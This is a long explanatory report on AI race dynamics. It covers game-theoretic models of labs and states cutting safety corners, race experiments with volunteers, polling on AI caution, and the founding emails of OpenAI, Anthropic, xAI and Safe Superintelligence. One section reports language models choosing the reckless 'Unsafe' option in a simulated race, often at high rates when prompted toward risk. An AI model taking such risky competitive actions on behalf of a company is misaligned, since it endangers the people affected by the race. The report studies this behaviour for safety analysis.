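Stafford and colleagues model two states that can wait and learn more, which the two-choice game does not allow. They subtract 1 from the usual payoffs, giving 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for disaster, and consider only values of e below 1. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, in steps, until the state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

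Their condition for a race with no risk is easy to derive. If two level states both wait until one has mastered the technology, each loses half the time, at an expected cost of e/2. Now suppose one of them deploys a weak, cautious version early. This ends the race with probability p, which includes a probability d of disaster. The state avoids the expected cost of e/2 in the cases where the race ends, and takes on a risk d of the worst outcome. The gamble pays if

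e × p > 2d

In one illustration by Stafford and colleagues, d is 1%. If p is 10%, two states with an e of up to 0.2 can both wait for the safe version, and the risk of disaster is zero.

The states may still not wait, because some of these races have more than one equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues report the safest. In their calculations, the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the reasons to cut corners are moderate. Each state will then hold back only if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game.

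At high enmity, a capable laggard is the main danger. It knows less than the leader, so the same version of the technology is riskier in its hands. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would probably not cut corners to catch up, but Russia might.

If the laggard is capable and hostile, other countries might therefore make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this too generally, and think that reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to deploy may work better.

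Their figures also show how a safer technology can raise the total risk. Suppose e is 0.3. If the strongest version a state can build has more than about a 20% risk of causing a disaster, neither state deploys it. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, they deploy it only when they are level, and below about 17% they always deploy it. So research that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would raise the risk of the whole race. The same thing happens at e = 0.6, but the states keep deploying the strongest version at higher levels of risk.

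Safety research is more likely to raise the risk of disaster when enmity is low. Suppose it raises a racing lab's safety from 0.8 to 0.95. Racing is then less dangerous, so the prisoner's dilemma begins at e = 0.11 instead of 0.45. Two labs with e = 0.3 that had trusted each other to be careful will now both race, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 5%. Two labs with e = 0.6 were already racing, so the research cuts their risk from 20% to 5%.

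### A commercial prize

The labs in Gan's model don't dislike each other, but their payoffs still imply a value of e. Each of the three labs keeps its business unless there is a catastrophe, and in the main scenario the winner also gets a prize worth three times as much as its business. If the business is worth 1, winning is worth 4, losing 1 and catastrophe 0, so e is 3/4.

Gan also calculated the risk for smaller and larger prizes, keeping the strength of the contest the same.

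| Prize, as a multiple of a lab's business | Enmity, e | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 81% |

How much a head start counts makes a similar difference to the risk. In the main scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which gives it a 55% chance of winning against two competitors who are level with each other. If a head start counted for half as much, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%, as it would if the prize were a third as large.

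Gan explains the race by asking how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a lab to accept it. Labs acting together would accept the delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting their money a month later. A lab acting alone would demand a reduction of about 8.3 points. Only 0.5 points of the difference arise because the lab ignores the losses that a catastrophe would cause its rivals. The other 7.5 points make up for its lower chance of winning the prize.

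When Gan removes the contest from the model, the labs cut the share of their computing power that goes into capability research from 50% to 0.33%. The dangerous period then lasts 55 months, and the risk falls to 12%. Under a common rule the risk would be 6%, so removing the contest achieves 91% of the reduction that a common rule would.

But it closes only 39% of the gap if each lab already takes full account of the danger it creates for all the labs. The two motives multiply, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm it does will race for a smaller prize than a lab that ignores none of it.

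In this model, coordination does not hold by itself at any level of enmity. Even at e = 0, three labs would go somewhat faster than if they chose their speeds jointly. The two labs in the earlier game can be perfectly safe at low e because they have only two choices, and the smallest possible defection creates an 18% risk. Gan's labs can speed up by small amounts, each of which adds a small risk, and the lab that speeds up bears only a third of their joint loss.

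One lab's restraint influences the others, but not by much. If a single lab slows to the pace the labs would have chosen together, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With a different prize, the rivals might speed up in response to a small act of restraint.

Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario, and the model fails in some others. Gan assumes that the labs put half their computing power into research, but no strength of contest makes them do so if the dangerous period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. In the model, the labs also choose one pace at the start and keep to it, so none can slow down when it sees a rival do so.

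### Seeing the rival stop

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds it. Under what they call pacing, a firm that is behind catches up, a firm that has gone too far ahead waits, and once both are level with the threshold, they advance together at the speed of safety research.

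They find the same three cases as in the two-choice game, but here the danger varies while the firms' rivalry stays the same. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. When it is intermediate, both are equilibria. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

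Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival responds. The longer the rival takes to respond, the more the firm gains by abandoning restraint.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can't restart once they stop. When the danger is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, which makes this an assurance game. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, both stop, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and, now running alone, will do best to stop as well.

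If the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. The outcome also depends on trust, which is how sure each firm is that its rival isn't "crazy", meaning a firm that would never stop. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

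Up to a point, better monitoring can make mutual restraint harder. When a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster detection removes this problem.

*Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed: "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

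The answers fit an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. Two labs with e = 0.6 would both prefer that everyone be careful, and could truthfully say so. The games differ in whether a lab would keep to the pause once its rivals had also paused and nobody was checking, and neither man's answer settles that.

### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

Roussel, Stafford, Gan and their colleagues all find that restraint becomes easier, or at least no harder, as the gap between winning and losing narrows. There is less agreement on whether the prospect of a worse disaster also makes restraint easier. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't deter anyone from racing.

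Tan considers two players who are close to being able to deploy artificial general intelligence. Suppose that deploying lowers a player's payoff by 10, that the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and that a disaster would lower each player's payoff by 100. The winner gets the AI's full value, V, and the loser gets none of it. The player that deploys expects 0.8V − 20 − 10, where the 20 is the expected loss from a disaster. The player that holds back while its rival deploys expects −20. The expected loss from a disaster is the same either way, so each player would rather be the one to deploy whenever V is more than 12.5.

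At that value, a player that deploys expects to lose money, since deploying is profitable on average only if V is more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region", where both players race although each expects to lose by racing. If a disaster cost 1,000 instead of 100, a player would expect to break even only at a V of 262.5, but at 12.5 it would still rather deploy than be beaten.

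Sharing the prize changes the result. If the loser got 40% of the value, neither player would rush to deploy until V reached 62.5, and at that point deploying would no longer carry an expected loss. With an equal split, neither would have any reason to go first.

Tan's result differs from Roussel and colleagues' because Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy an equally risky AI if the player doesn't. Holding back then does nothing to reduce the danger. In the game with two labs, holding back against a racing rival would also do nothing if a careful lab could never beat a racing one. A lab would then race against a racing rival at any e above zero, however terrible the disaster. But it would still be careful with a careful rival at any e below 0.4, whereas Tan's players don't have the option of mutual restraint.

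The two results cover different situations. A worse disaster can keep two rivals from starting to race, but it does little to stop a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution if it showed that the rival was far from deploying. If it showed that the rival was nearly ready, a player that was behind might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

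Suppose one of Tan's players considers its own AI 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%. If a disaster costs 100, letting the rival deploy has an expected cost of 40, compared with 20 for deploying its own AI. The player would therefore rather deploy than let its rival do so, even if its own AI were worth nothing. Tan calls this reason to deploy the "saviour premium". It comes from distrust of the rival's AI, and it grows with the severity of the disaster.

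A worse disaster lowers enmity (e) towards zero but doesn't change distrust. In the two-choice game, a lab with e = 0 would still race against a rival that had promised to be careful if it believed the rival's AI would be less than 55% safe even with the best precautions the rival could take. A shared fear of catastrophe can therefore bring together rivals that think equally well of each other's precautions, but drive apart those that don't.

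Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing is also open to question. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning would let a state dominate the losers completely. If they are right, W is well below 1, and restraint is possible with a less severe disaster than W = 1 would require. Whether governments see defeat as equal to catastrophe is a separate question.

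The bleakest case is a race between states that care only about their relative position. Suppose each state values its own capability minus its rival's, and the winner has a capability of 1 and the loser 0. Winning is then worth 1, losing is worth −1, and a disaster that leaves both states with nothing is worth 0. Each state therefore prefers disaster to losing, and e is 2.

At e = 2, the two labs would get the same payoff from mutual care as from mutual racing, so they would gain nothing from an agreement. A state with e = 2 would care about power but not about destruction that falls equally on both sides. If it also minded the destruction, and thought a disaster four times as bad as winning was good, its e would fall to 0.4. In the two-choice game, it would then be careful if it were confident enough that its rival would be too.

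## Experiments and surveys on the wish to win

The theoretical models don't show how much real people mind losing, or whether they race as predicted. Experimenters have had volunteers race each other for small sums of money, and pollsters have asked the public whether it would accept slower AI if a rival country gained. Almost none of the participants have any say in how AI is built.

### A race between strangers

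In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired volunteers at random over the internet, and each volunteer played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. The sample they analysed was 44% South African and 11% Polish, with an average age of 28.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Each choice also earned points.

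| Points earned in a round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

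The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. A player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict how that player raced. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the 10% version, in which people chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

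The money explains a good deal of why players race this hard at a maximum risk of 90%, though such racing looks like a strong wish to win. Even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, while the risk builds up slowly. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each ends with 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once in those rounds, against a rival who never does, wins the prize with a setback risk of only 10% and can expect about 99 points.

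The prize alone puts e near the top of its scale for these players. Someone who has earned 10 points from the rounds ends with 110 for winning, 10 for losing and 0 after a setback, so e is 100/110, or about 0.91. Dislike of the rival could raise it only slightly. Unlike the disaster in the models, the setback harms only the winner, so a player had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness except that it might make them lose the race.

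One way to look for a taste for winning is to compare people with a model of players who copy whichever strategy earns most. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives that model's predictions as 99% Unsafe at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. People chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. A taste for winning should have pushed all three figures above the predictions, but the first two are far below. It seems more likely that people were unsure what to do or were experimenting, which would produce figures near a half at every risk level. Fernández Domingos and Han also had to assume a lot of noise to fit the model to their data.

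The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of a player's next one. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after it had chosen Safe. Players may have been retaliating, which would be something like enmity, or trying to keep up with a rival that had just gained half a step. The experiment can't separate the two. The link was much weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in a second analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

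The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is thinner than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result is barely significant, and it stops being significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their planned comparisons had failed, and they say the patterns don't establish cause.

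### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the first experiment, ran the same race with seven language models. Five were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the same rounds.

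Each model's play also varied much less than people's did. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe ones. Some models responded to risk far more sharply than people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54% over the same range.

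It isn't clear that the models were following the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 37% of those about the current state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. That model wasn't one of the seven, and larger ones may do better.

The models were very sensitive to instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive was a risk-taker, rather than very cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence about how people feel, though they may still matter if companies let AI agents make competitive decisions.

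Neither experiment measured the effect of a player's feelings about the rival. The human players faced anonymous strangers, and nobody told them that the other company was foreign, dishonest or an old enemy. Pham and colleagues wrote two prompts, one in which rival firms do better through mutual restraint and one in which they do better only at each other's expense. The second comes close to describing high enmity, but Pham and colleagues report results only for their prompts about risk. Even a large effect from the other two prompts would mostly show that the models follow instructions.

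### Wanting to win for its own sake

Economists have studied contests in the laboratory for decades. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, people often take bigger risks when they have little chance of winning otherwise, or when the winner takes more of the prize. These findings mostly concern the winner's advantage, which the experimenters create with money.

Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental Comparison of Multi-Stage and One-Stage Contests*, tested for a wish to win apart from money by inviting people to bid their own earnings for a prize worth nothing. About two in five made a bid. They paid only for winning, so they would prefer their own win to a rival's even if the prize were split equally whoever won.

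Spite is harder to find because people hide it. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Abbink and Sadrieh gave pairs of people money and let each destroy part of the other's. They gained nothing by doing so, and the other person had not harmed them and was not competing with them. When the victims couldn't tell who was responsible, people destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

Chen and Li's *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2009) comes closest to measuring the difference between a friendly and an unfriendly rival. They sorted people into groups by criteria as minor as taste in paintings, then had them divide money with members of their own group and of the other one. From these choices, they estimated that people's envy of someone earning more than them was 93% lower when that person belonged to their own group. If something similar holds for AI developers, a lab's enmity toward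 another lab could depend heavily on whether its leaders see the other as on their own side. Nationality, a much stronger bond than taste in paintings, might matter even more.

These experiments involve only a few pounds or dollars, so what they imply for AI developers depends on how the wish to win grows with the stakes. If people value winning for its own sake at a fixed amount, that amount would be trivial next to the value of a leading AI company. If the wish to win grows with the importance of the contest, just as pride in a world championship is surely greater than pride in a club game, it could add a lot to e in the most important contests. Laboratory experiments can't settle this, because nobody can pay volunteers a prize as large as the value of a leading AI company.

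### What Americans would give up

Polls have the opposite weakness. Pollsters can ask about the real stakes, but the answer costs the respondent nothing. The answers also mix enmity with fear. On the payoffs of the original race, a person's expected payoff is the chance of no disaster, minus e times the chance that the rival wins safely. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if

fall in the chance of disaster > e × rise in the chance of a safe rival win

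Someone who thinks slowing down would cut the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points and raise China's chance of a safe win by 20 should favour it if their enmity, e, is below 0.5. If they think it would cut the risk by only 2 points, with the same gain for China, they should favour it only if e is below 0.1. People may therefore support slowing down because they think it would greatly reduce the risk, even if they badly want to beat China, or because they care little about beating China, even if they think it would reduce the risk only slightly.

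Change Research, an American polling firm, put the most direct question to 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead in AI to China. Republicans were more divided than Democrats, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them. In March 2025, the firm asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally and got a similar result. A majority in the same survey also supported slowing China's AI development, so these voters weren't indifferent to who wins.

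Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey that asked American adults whether the government should keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Balara (2025) reported in December on a Fox News poll in which registered voters chose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* came out on September 30, 2026. An older survey by America's New Majority Project asked about policies that limit rapid AI development. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a September 2026 *Politico* poll of over 2,000 adults.

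| Poll | The cautious option | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% | 9% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Balara | Develop carefully, rather than fast to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| America's New Majority Project | Limit rapid development | 66% | 19% |
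| Landymore | Pause development outright | 48% | 28% of Harris voters, 40% of Trump voters |

Support falls as the cautious option gets more drastic. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed safety standards that might slow AI down, while 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Nearly half of Americans agreed with a pause in the *Politico* poll, but only 30% chose stopping when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down. Some people who agree with a pause may therefore want something less drastic.

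Support for a halt also depends on how the thing to be stopped is described. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is well above the 48% who supported pausing AI now, and most respondents have never used superintelligence and wouldn't miss it.

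Mentioning China increases support for speed less than one might expect. In the Gallup poll, 9% favoured speed and 11% were unsure. In the Fox News poll, which paired speed with the argument about China, about 20% favoured it. Some of that difference may come from undecided people whom the wording tipped towards speed, and some from people who would have preferred not to answer. America's New Majority Project found that support for limits weakened when its pollsters raised the possibility that limits would let China become the world leader, but only a minority still favoured rapid development. TIME reported an earlier poll in which large majorities of both parties rejected the argument for racing ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China.

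People are just as cautious when the question doesn't mention a rival. In a Harris poll from May 2025 (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025), 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly even if that meant making mistakes, close to the Fox News figure. Millennials were the keenest on speed, but 63% of them preferred to go slower. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, June 2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters, reports that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute argues for regulation and chose its own questions, but its result agrees with polls by organisations that don't argue for regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters think it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

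### How much Americans want to be first

Americans want their country to win, though mostly not very intensely. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, found that 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. The two polls probably measured the same opinion, and Pew's 43% are the people who hold it strongly.

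Competing with China ranks low when pollsters ask people to rate several goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

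The wish to lead varies widely between groups. According to Pew, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican call leadership extremely or very important, against 34% on the Democratic side. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% say this, against 26% of those under 30. Beliefs about the danger differ less between the parties. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Pausing AI had the support of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. The partisan difference over a pause may therefore come partly from enmity towards China and only partly from different views of the risk, although Trump voters may also dislike regulation.

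Voters who want safety rules can be wrong about what the rules would achieve. If the United States slows down and China races ahead with equally dangerous systems, the risk of disaster may hardly fall. Pollsters who mention China tell respondents that it might take the lead, but not how careful it would be. A respondent who assumes that a Chinese win would be safe might change their answer on learning otherwise, out of distrust rather than enmity.

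### China and other countries

Evidence about the Chinese public is much scarcer. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. As the state news agency, Xinhua has reason to publicise a cheerful result, and the question isn't about rivals. But a public that sees little danger may reject restraint even if it bears the rival no ill will. By the formula above, someone who thinks that slowing down would cut the risk of disaster by only 1 point and raise America's chance of a safe win by 20 points should oppose it unless e is below 0.05.

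People elsewhere seem to separate who is ahead from whom they trust. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, June 2026) describes a survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the polling firm Public First. Most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China did worse on trust. This is evidence about distrust, and perhaps also about what people think China would do with a safe win, but we can't distinguish the two from a single question about trust.

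### Researchers and the people in charge

AI researchers know more about the danger than the public, and some of them work for the developers. Roussel and colleagues cite survey answers from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of human control. These answers cover only the left-hand side of the formula, so they reveal little about e. A researcher who thought that slowing down would remove a 10% risk but raise a rival's chance of a safe win by 50 points should favor slowing down only if e is below 0.2. To measure e, a survey would have to state both numbers, name the rival, and ask whether the researcher favors slowing down.

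Employees who signed a public statement in July 2026 are closer to the decisions, but they chose to sign it, and the statement gave colleagues who disagreed no way to record their view.

The people who run AI companies differ from poll respondents in ways that mostly point to a higher e. They would receive much of the money and credit from winning, whereas a voter would get a small share of whatever the country gains. They also chose to enter the race, and people with little wish to win would be less likely to start an AI company or rise to the top of one. Most of the public doesn't identify with these leaders. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, so an American may want the United States to lead without much caring which firm does it, or may not want any of them to.

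Leaders could instead have a lower e than voters. Several have said they believe their technology could kill everyone, and leaders who believe this see a much larger gap between a rival's win and disaster than a vaguely worried voter does, which lowers e. A poll of the leaders wouldn't settle the question, because their answers would reach rivals, regulators and investors. A chief executive willing to run a 30% risk of catastrophe to stop a competitor from winning safely would have strong reason to give a pollster a smaller number.

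## Founding documents: why a safety-focused company should be at the frontier

The leaders of AI companies have good reason to mislead a pollster, but several of them wrote down why they were starting a company, sometimes in private emails that later became evidence in court. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all began with founders who expected someone else to build powerful AI and didn't want that to happen. Some objected to a rival's aims, which is enmity, and some thought a rival was careless, which is distrust. Others feared that a single winner would hold too much power. That fear counts as enmity when it is about a rival, because the founder would object even if the rival won safely, but founders can also have the same fear about their own side.

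### OpenAI against Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit to make sure the technology belonged to the world. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

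Altman didn't explain what was wrong with Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind the year before. He came closer to an explanation in June, when he proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", in a future where many people shared the power. He suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide what was good for the world when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Altman was pitching to a possible donor, so these emails may be better evidence of what would persuade Musk than of what motivated Altman.

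Musk's own reasons are clearer. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* reports that in November 2015 he suggested calling the lab "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Three months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Tech Emails Files, an online collection of such messages, includes an email from December 2018, after he had left OpenAI's board, in which he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk feared that the AI would work and that one man would command it, and he did not complain in any of these messages that Hassabis would lose control of it.

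Musk had a different complaint about Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Commenters on the *OpenAI Email Archives* quote a 2023 interview in which he said Page hadn't taken AI safety seriously enough. They also quote a *New York Times* account of a party where Page described a digital utopia in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". Musk was setting up a competitor when he gave the interview, so he had a motive to exaggerate. But if the story is roughly right, the two men disagreed about what counts as a disaster. Enmity is separate from distrust only when rivals agree on that. Page could have built the future he wanted, safely by his own standards, and Musk would still have considered it a catastrophe.

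In 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and one proposed share table gave Musk 51.2% and Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever about 11% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk ended the discussions that afternoon.

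A person who objects to anyone having sole control values their own monopoly no more than a rival's. If both are worth 0.5 to them, and disaster is worth 0, winning is worth no more than losing, so e is 0. Sutskever and Brockman reasoned roughly this way. Musk wanted to be the first controller, so he apparently minded Hassabis's monopoly more than his own, even allowing for his promise to give up control.

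The founders wanted to prevent a monopoly by having several strong labs. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired*, which Musk approved, saying that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This works against a dictator, but in the original model, a race with public capabilities is most dangerous when the labs are at the same level. Sutskever saw part of the problem. In January 2016, Musk forwarded a warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Otherwise, he said, somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware might use its work to build an unsafe system.

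Within a few years, the founders wrote more about catching up with Google. In December 2016, Musk wrote that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. By January 2018, he thought OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, agreed. Field reports that he added that a lab that was too poor to compete seriously but still published its research might be helping Google for free. Musk also wrote about China. After reading in July 2017 about Beijing's plans for AI, he wrote that China would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course.

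Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the nonprofit mission. A nine-person jury found he had waited too long to sue, and the court dismissed the claims on May 18, 2026 (Ortutay, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal because the jury had never ruled on the merits (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late*, 2026). So the trial didn't settle whether the founders broke their promises. The emails are still good evidence of what they told each other, although lawyers picked many of them to win a case.

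### The Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that to address AGI's effects on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. It offered no argument for this in the Charter. Karpathy's email from that January comes closest to one, but he was writing about keeping up with Google and didn't discuss whether being ahead would make anyone safer.

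On paper, OpenAI had almost no enmity toward its rivals. It would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI, and it promised to assist any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" rival that came close to building AGI first. A careful rival with the wrong aims would not qualify, and OpenAI would judge both its aims and its care. OpenAI also wrote that it feared a late race without time for adequate precautions, though by its own principles it had to be one of the competitors.

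### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. At first, the rival they had in mind was OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible than the other leading companies. But its founders had also helped speed up the race before they left OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. This was an early version of the argument that a company should get to the frontier first and use its lead to be careful.

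Amodei has since added a fear about rivals' aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or just leave the technology to authoritarian governments, though he also thought it reckless to go too fast. Amodei would object even if an authoritarian government ran a perfectly controlled system, so this is enmity in the strict sense. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would "abuse the technology or develop it less safely".

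Musk founded xAI in 2023, after accusing OpenAI of training its AI to lie, and promised an AI that would seek the truth. His complaint was mostly about OpenAI's values. He had helped found OpenAI out of fear of Google, and he started xAI partly out of hostility to OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Musk "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us".

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with two others. They said they would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Their public statements named no rival and showed the least enmity of the four foundings. They objected to the conditions other labs worked under, which would make those labs careless no matter who ran them.

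### The argument in steps

The founders' reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not a careful developer helps to build it.
2. Developers differ in how safely they would build it.
3. To influence how AI is built, a developer needs to have some of the most capable systems.
4. So a careful developer should compete at the frontier.

A careful developer could do good by winning, so that the first powerful AI is a safe one, or by changing how its rivals build theirs. Safe Superintelligence seems to rely on winning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies on changing what rivals do. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

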